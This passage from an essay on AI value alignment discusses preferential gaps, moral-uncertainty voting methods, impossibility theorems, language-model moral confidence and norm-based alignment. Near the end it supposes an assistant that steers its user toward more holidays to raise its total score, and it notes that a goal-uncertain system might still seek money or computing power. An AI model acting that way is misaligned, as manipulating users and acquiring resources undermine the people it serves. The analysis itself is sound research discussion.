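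They also describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports using one function for many people. Suppose the system and all the people satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't apply if people's values violate the axioms.

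### Preferences with gaps

A person whose preferences contain no cycles may still lack a utility function because some of their preferences are missing. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives a test for telling a missing preference, or preferential gap, from indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap.

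In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A utility function can't represent gaps in preference like these. If "no preference" means equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

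Gaps in a judge's preferences can also lead to losses. Suppose a judge can't compare giving a kidney to a parent of three with giving it to someone who has waited nine years. The kidney is on its way to the parent, but the judge lets the hospital redirect it to the other patient, since neither choice is better. The judge then lets the hospital send it back, although the delay has taken a year off the kidney's useful life, because one year isn't enough to settle such a hard comparison. The parent ends up with a worse kidney than if the judge had refused both changes.

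Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. A judge that had passed up the undamaged kidney for the parent would then refuse to send the damaged one back. Refusing doesn't go against the judge's preferences, since it has no preference for sending the kidney back. Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent can foresee the offers and its definite preferences are transitive. The policy therefore protects a judge with gaps in its preferences, but not one whose preferences form a cycle.

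Gustafsson would object that a choice should depend only on the options still available, and by the second decision the undamaged kidney is no longer one of them. That principle is reasonable for people, but an engineer who can prevent a loss by making the system remember its past choices has good reason to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also agree with Thornley.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a more formal rule, under which the agent compares whole plans instead of single steps. A commenter on the post objected that this only moves the problem to the first step, because choosing a plan may settle the comparisons that the agent's incomplete preferences were supposed to leave open.

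Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete. They only need to meet a weaker condition, which is roughly that the gaps can be filled without creating a contradiction. The judge who can't compare the parent with the patient who has waited nine years meets this condition, but the judge whose preferences form a cycle doesn't.

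Gambles cause further trouble. Suppose a coin toss decides which of those two patients gets the kidney. Under the first plan, the parent gets it on heads and the other patient gets it on tails. The second plan reverses this and preserves the kidney slightly less well. The first plan seems clearly better, since both give each patient a 50% chance. But however the coin lands, the two plans give the kidney to different patients, and the judge has no preference between those results. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent should prefer the first plan anyway. A system with gaps in its preferences needs a rule for such cases, whereas expected utility supplies one automatically.

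Still, human values don't seem to rank every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. A utility function would give these people a ranking they don't have, and a system that acted on it might steer them towards a life they had never decided was better.

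### Several functions and one decision

One way to represent a gap in the system's preferences is to keep several utility functions and treat one option as better than another only if they all rank it higher. A function based on dependents would rank the parent above the patient who has waited nine years, and one based on waiting time would do the reverse, so the system would have no preference between them. But it might also have no preference in most other hard cases.

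One way to handle moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view or utility function is correct, is to give each function a credence, or probability of being right. The system then maximises the average of the functions' scores, weighted by credence, much as Dewey's value learner does with its pool of candidates.

The difficulty is that the functions may use different scales. Suppose one function has a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and they disagree completely about options X and Y:

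| | Option X | Option Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First function (weight 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Second function (weight 0.4) | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average if we double the second function's scores | 0.6 | 0.8 |

X wins at first, and Y wins after the doubling. Yet the doubled function represents the same preferences as the original, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. More evidence about which function is correct would change the weights, but we still wouldn't know how to compare the units.

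Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, try to avoid the comparison by using a vote among moral theories. Their principle is that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale. In their first method, Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The system multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total.

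They tested this on small grid worlds based on trolley cases. In one of them, the agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a stranger in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm the agent causes, and treats pushing as especially bad. If five people are in danger, the scores are:

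| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting essentially never chose diverting, even though it looks like a good compromise. Each program learned to use its whole voting budget on its preferred option, so the theory with the higher credence won. For the same reason, the number of people in danger made no difference in the ordinary switch case. The stakes had some effect when the agent faced two trolleys in a row with one budget, because the programs could save votes for the more important decision.

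The second method, variance voting, prevents such tactics by calculating the votes directly from the scores. It takes each theory's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If the system only ever faced the decision in the table, both standard deviations would be 1.7. With equal credences, diverting would get 0.39 and each of the other options −0.20. Diverting would win whenever the credence in the utilitarian theory was between 25% and 75%.

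If the system expects many decisions, the method averages the variance over all of them, so a theory's votes count for more when the stakes are unusually high for that theory. Suppose the system has equal credence in a deontological and a utilitarian theory, half the trolleys threaten two people, and half threaten ten. In each case, the only alternative is to divert the trolley towards one person. The deontological vote against diverting is always 2. The utilitarian vote for diverting is 0.3 when two people are in danger and 2.8 when ten are, so the system diverts only to save the ten. If every trolley threatened ten people, both votes would be 2 and the ten-person case would be a tie. A verdict can therefore depend on which other dilemmas the system expects to meet.

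The system's choice can also depend on options that no theory recommends. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's grid worlds, the agent can trigger a "doomsday" event, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. Suppose ten people are in danger, the utilitarian theory has a credence of 60%, and this is the system's only decision. The system diverts the trolley if doomsday is not an option. If doomsday is an option, most of the utilitarian theory's influence goes toward preventing it, and the system does nothing. It would then divert the trolley only if the utilitarian credence exceeded 77%.

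A programmer could delete the doomsday option here, since both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to more complicated cases. Nash voting didn't have this problem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem explains why every voting method has some such drawback. If a method without randomness never picks an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative, and irrelevant options never change the result, then one theory must determine every result.

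Once the variances stabilise, variance voting is equivalent to maximising a fixed weighted sum of the theories' scores, so the system acts on a single utility function even though it stores the theories separately.

### Does uncertainty remove the conflict?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single, certain ranking. The argument starts from the impossibility theorems in population ethics. There is no consensus on which of the conflicting principles to give up, so building a system that just picks one to give up would be irresponsible. Learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because their choices contain the same conflict.

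Eckersley's first alternative is to leave some comparisons open. The system must leave at least two open in every cycle, because transitivity settles the last comparison once all the others are fixed. In the mere addition paradox, for example, it could leave open how A compares with A+ and with B.

The second alternative is to assign probabilities to rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the conflicting judgements, so the probabilities of violating each one must add up to at least 1. With n judgements, at least one must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For the three judgements about A, A+ and B, that minimum is one in three. For the 45 judgements that run from one person's agony to trillions of headaches, it is about 2%. A system could assign a probability of almost 98% to each of those 45 judgements while assigning 100% to at least one being wrong.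 Many people feel something close to this about such arguments.

But the system still has to act. Suppose it gives equal probability to three rankings, each of which violates a different one of the judgements about A, A+ and B:

| Ranking, best first | Judgement it violates |
| --- | --- |
| B, A+, A | A is better than B |
| A, B, A+ | A+ is no worse than A |
| A+, A, B | B is better than A+ |

If the system follows the more probable answer for each pair, it favours A+ over A, B over A+ and A over B, each with a probability of two-thirds. This recreates the cycle and the risk of a money pump. If it instead looks for the population most likely to be best, all three tie. If it gives each ranking numerical scores and maximises the average, it gets a single ranking, but that ranking always violates at least one judgement. The scale of the scores may determine which judgement it violates.

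Eckersley lists other responses, including doing nothing, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and asking a human, but accepts that none is ideal. A human who is asked may have the same three intuitions that caused the problem, and doing nothing is also a choice, as the trolley cases show.

Uncertainty therefore postpones the conflict instead of removing it. It can still help, because a system that treats a question as open can avoid irreversible decisions and look for a plan that does well under every ranking. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain goals would be less likely to disempower others. But if money or computing power would help under nearly every candidate function, a system could try to acquire them even if it were very uncertain about its goals.

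### Learning separate values, and the confidence of language models

A learner can at least keep people's values separate until it has to make a decision. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), the learner first works out what each value means in a particular setting, as a function that scores behaviour by that value alone. It then estimates how much weight each agent gives each value. The researchers tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

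This makes disagreements easier to interpret. Two drivers might agree about which routes are safe and which are fast, and differ only in how much they care about safety. But correlated values make the weights hard to learn. If the safest route is usually also the fastest, a driver's choices won't show which of the two they care about. Each agent's overall score is also a weighted sum, so each agent still has a single utility function, and the method represents disagreement between people better than conflict within one person.

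A language model could in principle represent a moral conflict by giving similar probabilities to both options. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 32 open-weight models using dilemmas based on the Moral Machine. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine considerations, such as age, number of lives and whether the car has to change course.

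Confidence varied more between models than between types of dilemma. People strongly favour saving more lives but are much less sure whether a car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both questions. A system that asked for help whenever its confidence was low would therefore often ask about the wrong cases.

Kwon and colleagues then made the models less certain by randomly dropping some of the connections they use to relate different parts of the text. With 10% dropped, the preferences of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the average human preferences from the Moral Machine. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

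This helps correct overconfidence, but the added uncertainty comes from random interference with the model, which is unrelated to the moral reasons on each side. The human averages are also an imperfect target, because pooled answers don't show how torn each person was.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role instead of with human preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for example, would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would try to be a good assistant.

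They mainly argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, so preferences are only evidence about what matters. Preferences also change. Someone may come to accept an oppressive situation because they see no alternative, and a system that satisfied their current preferences would help keep them in it. Even a complete and consistent set of preferences may be morally unacceptable, and expected utility theory provides no test for that.

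Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to utility functions for narrow tasks. People planning a trip are usually willing to trade cost against comfort, and a single score can represent this well enough. The danger is in adding up scores across tasks. Suppose an assistant expects to score 10 for booking a holiday and 4 for helping with taxes. If it maximises its total score, it has an incentive to persuade its user to plan more holidays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such a system could rank outcomes within each task but have preferential gaps between tasks, so that it has no reason to steer the user towards any particular task. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

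The proposal gives a sensible answer to some dilemmas. A good assistant helping someone decide whether to emigrate would explain what is at stake and leave the decision to them, without needing to rank the two lives.

It helps less when the system has to make the decision itself. A program that allocates kidneys can't leave the choice to Ada, Ben and Carl, and standards such as "help those who benefit most" and "respect the queue" conflict just as preferences do. Negotiation can still produce a decision that people have reason to accept as fair. For example, a hospital could adopt the queue as its rule even if half the staff would have ranked the patients differently.

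People may also fail to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on standards is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes, and that people can use separate systems if their choices don't affect anyone else. If actual agreement is impossible, they suggest using the norms people would agree to under suitable conditions. But somebody has to choose those conditions, and different conditions may lead to different norms. Carlsmith raised the same difficulty about idealised values.

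### How developers give language models values

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, common methods for training language models already resemble their proposal, although developers describe them in terms of preferences. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2022 that their method aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". But the raters mostly judged whether responses met standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced the same year, makes such standards more explicit by using written principles.

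The first of these methods involves a utility function of a kind, the reward model, which developers use to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. But the reward model scores responses to prompts, not futures. This process doesn't require the finished model to list the possible consequences of a response, give each one a utility and choose the best. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found describe the choices models make after training, and developers didn't have to specify them.

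This lets developers train a model without deciding which futures are best. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which of three patients should get a kidney, and raters prefer a response that sets out each patient's claim and leaves the decision to the doctor. The reward model will learn to score that response highly, and nobody has to rank the patients. If the hospital later has the chatbot choose the patient itself, its training on such responses may give it little guidance.
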